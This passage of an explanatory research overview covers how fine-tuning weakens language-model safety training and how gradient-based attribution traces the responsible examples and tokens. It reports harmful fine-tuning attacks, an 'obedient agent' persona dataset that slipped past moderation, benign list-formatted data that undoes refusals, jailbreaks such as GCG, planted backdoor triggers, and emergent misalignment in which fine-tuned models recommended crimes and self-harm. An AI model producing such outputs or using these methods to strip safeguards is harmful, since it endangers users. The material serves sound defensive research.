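# Tracing which training tokens erode safety behaviour during fine-tuning

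## How fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour and how the damage is measured

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to a task such as customer support or medical question answering. Most models that companies release have already gone through safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Fine-tuning can weaken that behaviour, sometimes when the person who assembled the data didn't intend this. Each small unit of text in the dataset contributes separately to the training, so it makes sense to ask which units weakened the behaviour.

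### Training on the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training compares those probabilities with the token that does come next. The per-token cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token:

$$\ell_t = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

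Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Suppose the training answer begins with "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. Training then uses the gradient to move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Tokens to which the model gave a low probability therefore tend to change the weights more than tokens to which it gave a high one.

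Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the response tokens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), for example, excludes the system prompt, the user's message and all preceding turns from the loss, although the model still reads them. Excluding tokens in this way is called loss masking, and it can also be used within a response. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) gives each response token a weight of one or zero, and a token with weight zero stays in the text as context but has no loss. If "two" is masked in "Take two tablets daily", the model is not trained to write "two" at that point, but it still learns to write "tablets" after "Take two".

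Many of the experiments in this field use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds a scaled product of two thin matrices, giving $W + sBA$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, whereas at rank 32, $A$ and $B$ together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many. This reduces the computing resources needed for training, and it keeps what the model learns during fine-tuning separate from the original weights. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that switching off the addition restores the original model for comparison, with very little extra memory.

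Models learn to refuse through the same training process. Developers train the model on pairs such as a request for help with a burglary and the answer "I cannot fulfill your request". They typically follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward signal favours the acceptable ones. The resulting model, before any further fine-tuning, is the reference model.

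To say how far a fine-tuned model has moved from its reference model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose a harmful request leads the reference model to open with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1, while the fine-tuned model gives each a probability of 0.5. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference model is then about 0.51. It would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities. Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result to 0.37.

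### Three routes to damage

The most direct way to weaken a model's safety behaviour is to fine-tune it on openly harmful answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful instructions with harmful answers for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer on a five-point scale. The share of answers rated most harmful rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The same attack on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat took five gradient steps and raised the share from 0.3% to 50%. Both models are now old, but these results shaped later work.

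Ordinary-looking data is a less obvious way to weaken safety behaviour, and the same experiments tested two versions of it. In one, the attacker wrote ten conversations in which the model takes the name "AOA", for absolutely obedient agent, and meets harmless requests with a promise to obey. None of the moderation tools the team tried flagged any of these examples, and neither did the GPT-4 judge, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses rose from 0% to 87.3% after ten passes over the data. The test prompts invoked the same persona, so the figure describes the model under that persona, but the persona prompt alone had not broken the original model. In the other version, there was no attacker. One pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful share from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass over the similar Dolly dataset raised it from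 4.5% to 23.9%. This damage is smaller than an attacker achieves, but not negligible. Some examples also seem to contribute more to it than others. He and colleagues showed in 2024 that gradients can be used to find a small benign subset that does disproportionate harm, as *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the team named emergent misalignment. They praised dictators and recommended crimes, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a pre-registered set of 48.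 In the team's control experiment, the prompts presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on four flawed datasets, its rate rose from 0.08% to between 4% (code) and 26% (security advice). This failure is distinct from the loss of refusal, because such a model can still turn down a direct harmful request while its answers to open-ended questions get worse (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

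The effect is less general than the headline results might suggest. When Nadaf repeated the code experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the security-course versions 4.5% to 8.0%, so the well-known contrast between them was missing and, if anything, reversed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces an apparently instant recovery from misalignment largely to differences in response length between the datasets. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, the recent Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. This may be due to the method rather than the model, since their LoRA additions reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Narrow flawed data can clearly cause broad misbehaviour in many models, but a claim about which tokens cause it must be based on a model and a dataset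 in which the misbehaviour appears.

### Why the first tokens of a response matter

Refusals usually begin with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and that a Gemma model from Google opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. These openings can prevent most harmful answers even in a model with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the harmful requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when the team forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal naturally follows such an opening.

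The dependence runs the other way too. When the team forced the safety-trained model to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it carried on harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with ten tokens in 51.5%. One can see how this happens by splitting the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into its first token and the rest:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model begins one multiplied by the probability that it then continues. Safety training can bring this product to nearly zero by lowering the first factor alone, and it puts little pressure on the second. Human writers do not produce examples in which an answer starts giving a bomb recipe and then changes to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful beginning, so there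 is almost never a harmful continuation to penalize.

The early tokens of a harmful training answer have an unusually large effect because the safety-trained model gives a compliant opening very low probability, so the loss there is high and the gradient is large. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful prompt-answer pairs and found that its next-token probabilities moved furthest from the original model's at the first few positions. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They also showed that a training penalty concentrated on the first five tokens protects much of the refusal behaviour.

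Tokens later in a response can also erode safety. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned model, token by token, with its safe original and with a deliberately harmful model. The largest shifts toward the harmful model came at the start of the response, but tokens in the middle and near the end also shifted, including some innocuous words. Masking the first five tokens of every response made the model better on harmful requests than an ordinary fine-tune but worse on the intended task, because those tokens carry useful information in benign examples.

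The concentration at the start of the response reflects how developers have trained refusal, so different training could change it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that ordering the training data in stages suppresses unsafe text far into the response. At positions 20 to 100, the average suppression was 2.7 times that of the standard method. In a model trained this way, the tokens that undo refusal would probably be less concentrated at the start.

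### Measures of harm

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with under a stated test. The usual test is HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories built by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, with a strong language model as the judge. Papers differ in which answers they count. The 2023 paper counted only answers that received the worst of five ratings, while the 2024 paper counted every answer the judge found harmful. The 2024 paper also used "attack success rate" only for models under attack and "harmfulness rate" for the rest.

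*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) reports a safety score, the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judges safe, on HEx-PHI and on AdvBench, a second set of harmful requests. After training on a wholly harmful dataset, the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 4.85% on HEx-PHI and 3.27% on AdvBench. If the requests and judge are the same and each response is judged either safe or unsafe, the safety score is 100% minus the attack success rate.

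Win rate is a relative measure. Li and colleagues show GPT-4o two answers to each request, one from the model under test and one from a comparison model, and report how often it picks the tested model's answer. Their comparison model is an ordinary fine-tune on the full dataset, including the harmful examples. A win rate of 50% therefore means the tested model is as good as the undefended model, but it does not measure whether either model is safe.

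The measures can give very different results. In a hypothetical test using the same 100 harmful requests, a comparison model complies with 90 and a new model complies with 70.

| What the two models do | Requests | Judge prefers the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model complies, new model refuses | 20 | 20 |
| Both comply, the new model usually in less detail | 70 | 60 |
| Both refuse | 10 | 5 |
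| Total | 100 | 85 |

The new model has a win rate of 85% and an attack success rate of 70%. If two models both refused everything in equally good prose, each would win half the comparisons, so a perfectly safe model would have a win rate of 50%.

None of these measures captures emergent misalignment, which shows up on innocent questions. To measure it, researchers ask the model open-ended questions and have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment (roughly, how harmless and ethical it is) and on coherence. The emergent-misalignment rate is the share of answers that score below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. For example, a fluent answer that recommends fraud might count as misaligned with an alignment score of 10 and a coherence score of 90. The coherence threshold excludes word salad, which might score 5 and 20, so that a model that was merely broken by fine-tuning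 doesn't look malicious.

The conventions vary in small ways that can matter. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) and Kaczér and colleagues require coherence above 50 rather than at least 50. Nadaf found that the judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. The denominator also varies. If 20 of 100 answers are misaligned and another 20 are incoherent, the misalignment rate is 20% of all answers but 25% of coherent ones. Domingues and colleagues calculate the rate among coherent answers.

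Their larger criticism is that a single rate doesn't show which behaviours changed. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, each as a shift from the model's state before fine-tuning. The single rate on the eight standard questions correlated well with the overall size of the shift (rank correlation 0.84). But in 68% of the pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Averaged over their eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but still shifted discrimination by 0.18. A method that removes the tokens that cause one measured behaviour may well leave another in place.

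### What makes a token responsible

With a measure of harm in hand, one can say exactly what it means for a token to have caused damage. Train the reference model on the dataset as it stands. Then train it again from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, but with the loss of one response token set to zero and its text left in place. Writing $H$ for the chosen measure of harm, the token's responsibility is

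$$H(\theta_{\text{full}}) - H(\theta_{\text{without the token's loss}})$$

A positive value means that the trained model would have been safer without that token's loss, and the size of the value measures how much safer.

Nobody can answer this question directly at scale. The medical-advice data that Masud and Parvez studied has 409,330 response tokens, and the definition requires a separate training run for each. A single token would also rarely change a judged rate measurably. Researchers therefore replace $H$ with something smoother, typically the loss on a target set of unsafe outputs, and estimate each token's effect without retraining. This estimate is called an attribution score. Some attribution scores are not meant to estimate the counterfactual quantity. Masud and Parvez say theirs are "not leave-token-out influence", and they test by retraining whether the scores are still useful.

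Such tests mask many tokens at once, so they measure the effect of a group, which is not the sum of the tokens' separate effects. If "Sure" and "here is how" both teach the model to comply, masking either one alone might have little effect, because the other still teaches compliance, but masking both might have a large effect. The tests also average the loss in different ways, so they measure different counterfactuals. Masud and Parvez divide the total loss by the number of tokens that remain, so masking 40% of the tokens gives each remaining token about 1.67 times its former weight. Li and colleagues divide by the original number of tokens, which leaves the remaining tokens' weights unchanged.

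Responsibility in this sense depends on the counterfactual effect of training on a token or passage, whereas a content filter assesses only its content. Reddy and colleagues draw this distinction for whole examples. The obedient-agent conversations contain nothing a filter would flag, yet training on them broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. In Betley's control, the same vulnerable code had very different effects depending on the request that came before it, so inspecting the code alone could not have distinguished the two datasets. Text that looks harmful can also have little effect. Deep inside a harmful answer, the next harmful word may be so predictable from the words before it that its loss is close to zero, and masking it might change almost nothing.

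## Screening whole examples by their gradients

Gradient screening needs only one gradient per example. Retraining the model once for every token, or even once for every example, is impractical because a large fine-tuning dataset can hold almost a million examples. The gradient describes how training on an example would change the model's weights, so it can indicate damage even when the text looks harmless. Each example gets one attribution score, and the highest-scoring examples are removed before training starts.

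### From a gradient to a ranking

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ takes one training step on an example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$. The new weights are $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(z)$, where $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the example's response. The loss on some unsafe answer $z'$ then falls by approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta \, \nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z')$$

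A lower loss on $z'$ means the model gives the unsafe answer a higher probability. In a toy model with two weights, let the unsafe answer's gradient be (2, 1) and the learning rate 0.01. A training example with gradient (1, 0.5) has a dot product of 2.5 with the unsafe answer's gradient, so one step on that example lowers the unsafe answer's loss by about 0.025. An example with gradient (−1, 1) has a dot product of −1, so one step on it raises the loss by about 0.01.

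To screen a dataset, researchers compute the gradient of every training example and compress it into a shorter vector, called a gradient embedding. They embed a target set of unsafe answers in the same way and score each training example by its similarity to that set. Then they rank the examples from most to least similar and remove a chosen fraction from the top. A full influence function would also correct for the curvature of the loss, but many screens omit this correction because only the order of the examples matters.

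The formula holds for a single small step from the starting weights. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way, so a ranking is a prediction that still needs to be tested by retraining.

### Benign examples that undo refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched Alpaca and Dolly for the examples most likely to break a model's refusals, after using keywords to take out anything openly harmful. Their target set, which they call the harmful anchors, was ten instructions about illegal activities with harmful answers. The safe anchors were the same ten instructions with safe answers. Each candidate's score was

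$$g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

where $g(z)$ is the candidate's gradient and the other two are averages over the anchors. The team took gradients from the first ten response tokens only, since these usually show whether the model is refusing. They also scaled every gradient to the same length, because short responses otherwise rose to the top.

The ranking worked only when it included the safe anchors. When the team ranked Alpaca by similarity to the harmful anchors alone, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked examples, supposedly the safest, gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the 100 highest-ranked. With both sets of anchors, the rates were 3.8% for the lowest-ranked and 66.5% for the highest-ranked. This is probably because a harmful answer and a refusal of the same instruction share a topic and a language, and the subtraction cancels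 what they share.

These rates come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, tested on 520 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples gave 13.0%, and 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the benign examples with the highest gradient scores did as much damage as harmful ones. The best-known result, 71.0% on Alpaca, comes from a simpler variant that compares hidden states (the model's internal activations) instead of gradients. But on Dolly, hidden states gave 31.8% and gradients gave 53.3%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the hidden-state ranking was reversed, with its top 100 examples giving 18.3% and its bottom 100 giving 47.3%.

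Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions. To test whether the format itself mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is good causal evidence that format matters, because the content stayed nearly the same. It also fits with the importance of the first tokens, since a model that has learned to open with "1." is less likely to open with "I'm sorry".

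However, training for five epochs on 100 selected examples is an unusual way to fine-tune. One epoch on all of Alpaca gave 34.6%. The experiments show that a small benign subset can do great damage by itself, but they don't show that deleting such a subset from a large dataset would protect a model.

### SimpleLoRIF and SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues tested deletion directly. Most of them work at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, is a simplified version of LoRIF (low-rank influence functions), and most of it is about making gradients small enough to store.

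In each linear layer of a model, the gradient is a sum over token positions:

$$G = \sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at position $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. SimpleLoRIF multiplies both vectors by fixed random matrices that shrink them to 32 numbers each. The layer's gradient then becomes a 32 by 32 table, or 1,024 numbers, and similarities between examples stay roughly as they were. The method next replaces the table with its best rank-one approximation, the product $uv^\top$ of two vectors, which takes only 64 numbers. The similarity of two examples is

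$$s(z, z') = \sum_k (u_k \cdot u'_k)(v_k \cdot v'_k)$$

where $k$ runs over the layers. This is exactly the dot product of the two approximated gradients.

Reddy and colleagues also compute gradients only in the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the model. They chose four using a mathematics dataset and no safety data, by testing how well the embeddings predicted which test problems a model would newly solve after training. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Four blocks gave 0.684 and two gave 0.65, while six or eight added little.

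They then applied the method to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, using a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to compute the gradients. The process took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They grouped the target set, 43,469 unsafe responses from the SafeRLHF dataset, into clusters and scored each training example against a cluster's average. They then removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and named the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

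For comparison, they fine-tuned models on all of Tulu 3 and on three other versions, also 20% smaller. One left out random examples, another left out the examples that a Qwen 3 8B judge rated most unsafe, and the third left out those that ranked highest under the harmful-and-safe-anchor method. The main test was GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that appends 20 meaningless tokens to a harmful request and adjusts them over 500 steps to make the model comply. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

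| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Judge's 20% removed | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Anchor method's 20% removed | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and matches the result on Qwen, where the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%. The relative reduction was 20% on the small Llama, 14% on Olmo and 40% on the 8B Llama, but the 8B Llama started from a low rate, and there the judge's version was only 1.7 points worse than SafeTulu. Random removal raised Qwen's rate by 4.3 points, which gives some idea of the noise. Under ActorBreaker, an attack that leads the model toward the harmful request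 over several turns, SafeTulu lowered the rates by 3.0 to 6.7 points.

The safer models refused harmless requests at a rate within four points of the unfiltered models' rate, so they were not safer simply because they refused more. Scores on mathematics, coding and medical questions also changed little overall. The comparison omits the models before fine-tuning, so it shows that one dataset leaves a model less vulnerable than another, but not what share of the damage from fine-tuning the filter prevented.

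Removing more data does not always lower the attack success rate. On the small Llama, the rate was 33.7% with 10% of the data removed, 30.3% with 20% removed and 39.0% with 40% removed, which is slightly worse than with no filter. With the judge, the lowest rate was 35.0%, with 10% removed. Reddy and colleagues conclude that beyond some point a filter starts to remove examples that support safety. This may already be happening at 20%. Their filter removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 meant for safety training, including a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. SimpleLoRIF has no safe anchors, so a refusal might score highly because it shares a topic with the unsafe responses.

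Reddy and colleagues also looked for what the removed examples had in common. The judge had removed almost the same share of examples from each of three mathematics subsets, between 15.4% and 15.6%, whereas the gradient filter's share ranged from 7.9% to 19.4%. In one subset, where the model writes Python code and reads the result, error messages from failed code were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples. In another, the filter tended to remove word problems that carry quantities through a story and to keep problems with explicit algebra. The team suggests that direct answers might reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but calls these patterns "suggestive rather than established". The comparison shows only a correlation. A proper test would be to delete just the examples with error messages and retrain, which nobody has yet reported doing.

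### Tracing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a harder case for gradient screening, because insecure code and advice to commit fraud have almost no text in common. Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from two models already fine-tuned on insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure code examples by gradient similarity to those answers. An AUC above 0.5 means the insecure examples tended to score higher than the secure ones.

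| Model supplying the gradients | Target: its own family's harmful answers | Target: the other family's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after insecure-code fine-tuning | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, after insecure-code fine-tuning | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, before | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen, before | 0.552 | 0.535 |

The result for the fine-tuned Mistral is strong and the one for Qwen is weak. One model's gradients also work poorly on another model's responses. Using Qwen's gradients for Mistral's harmful answers gave an AUC of 0.247, which means the secure example outscored the insecure one in about three pairs out of four, and a filter built on those scores would have removed the wrong data. Larger models weren't reliably better. Among Qwen models without the insecure-code fine-tuning, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at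 32 billion.

The lower half of the table matters most for screening data in advance. The method performed near or below chance on both models before the insecure-code fine-tuning, so it could help explain a misaligned model but probably wouldn't have prevented one. Even the explanation is open to some doubt, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, and this difference alone could change the gradients.

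SafeTulu seems to contradict this, since screening examples with gradients from a small Qwen model without any such fine-tuning made Llama and Olmo models safer. Reddy and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3 examples are linked more directly to unsafe responses than code is to general malice, and that the link therefore depends less on the particular model.

Other researchers check their scores by retraining. In 2025, Louis Jaburi and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI used influence functions to filter out data that causes emergent misalignment. *Bergson* (2026), which describes the software they used, reports that this reduced misalignment as much as, and sometimes more than, filtering with the guardrail model WildGuard. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists the 2025 paper as a withdrawn conference submission, but much of the team has since published a fuller study.

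In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They built the target from the misaligned model's own answers to 44 questions, with ten answers per question. A judge scored the answers, and they weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore counted in opposite directions, much as the safe and harmful anchors do, and whatever the answers had in common tended to cancel out.

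Models trained on the full dataset had a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed it. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The team trained twelve models for each condition, so the differences are probably real. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference.

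Recognising bad advice is also a different task from predicting its effect. In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while the influence scores reached 0.9171. Yet filtering by influence worked at least as well as filtering with WildGuard. Paulo and colleagues could not determine what makes an example influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to score higher, but the correlation was moderate, and filtering by such qualities worked less well than filtering by influence.

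A model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time is still badly misaligned. Low-scoring examples also did harm. A model trained on only the least influential 5% of the data still gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for the most influential 5%. When nearly every example in a dataset does some harm, a ranking can show which ones do more, but removing the highest-ranked examples won't fix the model. Scores also carried over only partly to other models. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on automotive advice and sometimes negative on career and educational advice.

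### Targets made from concepts

The specific answers in a target set can contain irrelevant material. In one case, a misaligned model's answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks and free speech law, and ordinary influence functions linked it to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a direction $v$ in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and looks for training examples that would push the activations further along it. Its score replaces the gradient of the loss on an unsafe answer with the gradient of $v \cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the activation on a test input.

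They also tried two approximations that need less compute. The vector filter measures how far the activations on a training example already point along $v$. Projection difference takes this measurement and subtracts the same measurement for the answer the model would have written itself. They reasoned that the model learns little from an answer it would give anyway.

Kowal and colleagues tested all of these methods on four datasets, each half benign and half flawed, by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The approximations that need less compute did well when the flawed data was close in subject to the trait, as with misaligned opinions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on mathematics solutions that contained errors, which don't look evil even when training on them makes a model more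 evil.

On ordinary data, the vector filter did best and needed the least compute. Fine-tuning a Qwen2-7B base model on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people, raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest also gave 67 on the benchmark, with an evil score of 0.8. The evil scores were so low even without filtering that the safety gain is hard to judge.

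Hidden states can also reveal benign-looking examples that weaken refusals. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranked Alpaca examples using hidden states from the layers most sensitive to safety. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 worst-ranked examples raised attack success on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39%, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 best-ranked lowered it to 0%. Like the earlier anchor experiments, this shows the effect of training on only the selected examples, which is easier to demonstrate than the benefit of deleting harmful ones from the full dataset.

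### Planted harm and diffuse damage

Some of the most impressive results in this field come from the easier problem of finding openly harmful examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted 250 of them in a dataset of 5,000 and measured how many an attribution method could recover. Picking at random would be right 5% of the time. Their method, RepT (representation gradient tracing), describes each example by two vectors from a single layer. One is the hidden state at the last prompt token, which summarises the request. The other is the gradient at the first response token, taken with respect to the hidden state instead of the weights, which shows how that state would have to change to produce the answer.

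When the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mixture and traced its harmful answers, 98.8% of RepT's top 250 examples were planted ones, compared with 24.0% for LESS, an established method based on weight gradients. The results on Qwen2.5-7B were 96.6% and 29.2%. In another task, where the planted examples taught the model a hidden trigger, RepT's precision was again close to 100%, while most of the other methods were little better than chance.

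These high scores may depend heavily on the kind of data. The planted examples pair harmful requests with harmful answers, and the traced answers were also responses to harmful requests. A method that includes a summary of the request could match the two by subject, without measuring how training on an example changes the model. Matching by subject is useful for finding poisoned data, but it would be much less useful on Tulu 3, where the most damaging examples might be arithmetic problems.

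Even openly unsafe text consists largely of ordinary words. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026) identifies this as a weakness of methods that summarise a whole text in one vector. Every unsafe target answer contains stop words and harmless facts, which also affect which training examples match it. The paper's method reduces the contribution of such tokens in both the target answers and the training examples before comparing them. It outperformed leading methods, most of them based on moderation classifiers, at finding jailbreak data and gender bias.

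Researchers who plant examples in a dataset can count how many of them a method finds. Diffuse damage comes from many examples that each contribute a little, and no one can label them by reading, so the only convincing check is to remove the flagged examples, retrain and measure the harm again. The gains on this test are smaller, such as 10.7 points for SafeTulu on Qwen and about 5 points for bad career advice. Precision close to 100% on planted data is therefore weak evidence of how much a screen would help with a dataset where nothing was planted.

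Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* is an encouraging example of work on unplanted data. It studies a harmful behaviour that arose by itself while OLMo 2 was being trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers ranked the pairs, then retrained the model after either removing the top 30,000 or swapping their preferred and rejected answers, which reduced the behaviour. This behaviour is easier to trace than a general weakening of refusals because it came from a particular stage of training, and the model can be compared before and after that stage.

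### Mixed responses

All of these methods rank each example by a single number, but a response can contain both good and bad advice. For example, a 200-token answer about treating a fever might contain 180 sound tokens and 20 that recommend a dangerous dose. If the sound part contributes −3 to the score, because training on it would move the model away from the target set, and the dangerous part contributes +2, the total is −1. The example then ranks as safer than a neutral one, and the dangerous dose stays in the dataset. If the sound part contributed 0 instead, the total would be +2, and the screen might remove the whole example, including the 180 sound tokens.

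Scaling gradients to equal norm can make an unsafe passage even harder to detect, because a long safe passage in the same example increases the norm of the whole gradient and so shrinks the unsafe passage's share. Methods that use only the start of a response can also miss unsafe content that comes later. The anchor method ranks examples by ten response tokens and RepT by one, so neither ranking would reflect a dangerous dose in the last sentence unless the prompt or opening hinted at it.

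An answer that is mildly harmful throughout can get the same score as one that is mostly excellent but has a single terrible sentence, although it would make sense to drop the first and mask only that sentence in the second. RepT comes closest to dealing with this. For examples that already rank highly, it can also score each response token by comparing the gradient at that token with the gradients from the unsafe answer, but a mixed response with a low rank would not have its tokens scored. The denoising approach also treats some tokens as more important than others, but it uses them to judge whole examples. SimpleLoRIF sums over token positions and stores only a rank-one summary of the result, so the tokens' separate contributions cannot be recovered.

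## Dividing an example's influence among its tokens

Scoring each token separately would show how much of the fever answer's total score came from the dangerous dose and how much from the sound advice around it. The split takes one line of algebra. The difficulty is that a token can have "influence" in two senses, and loss masking removes only one of them.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The idea comes from statistics, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise $J(\theta)$, the average loss over $N$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises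 $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead. At the new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$ the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \, \nabla L(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives

$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

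Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. By the chain rule, the loss $\ell(z')$ on an unsafe answer changes at the rate $-\nabla \ell(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$. Reversing the sign gives a score that is positive when training on the example makes the unsafe answer more likely:

$$I(z) = \nabla \ell(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

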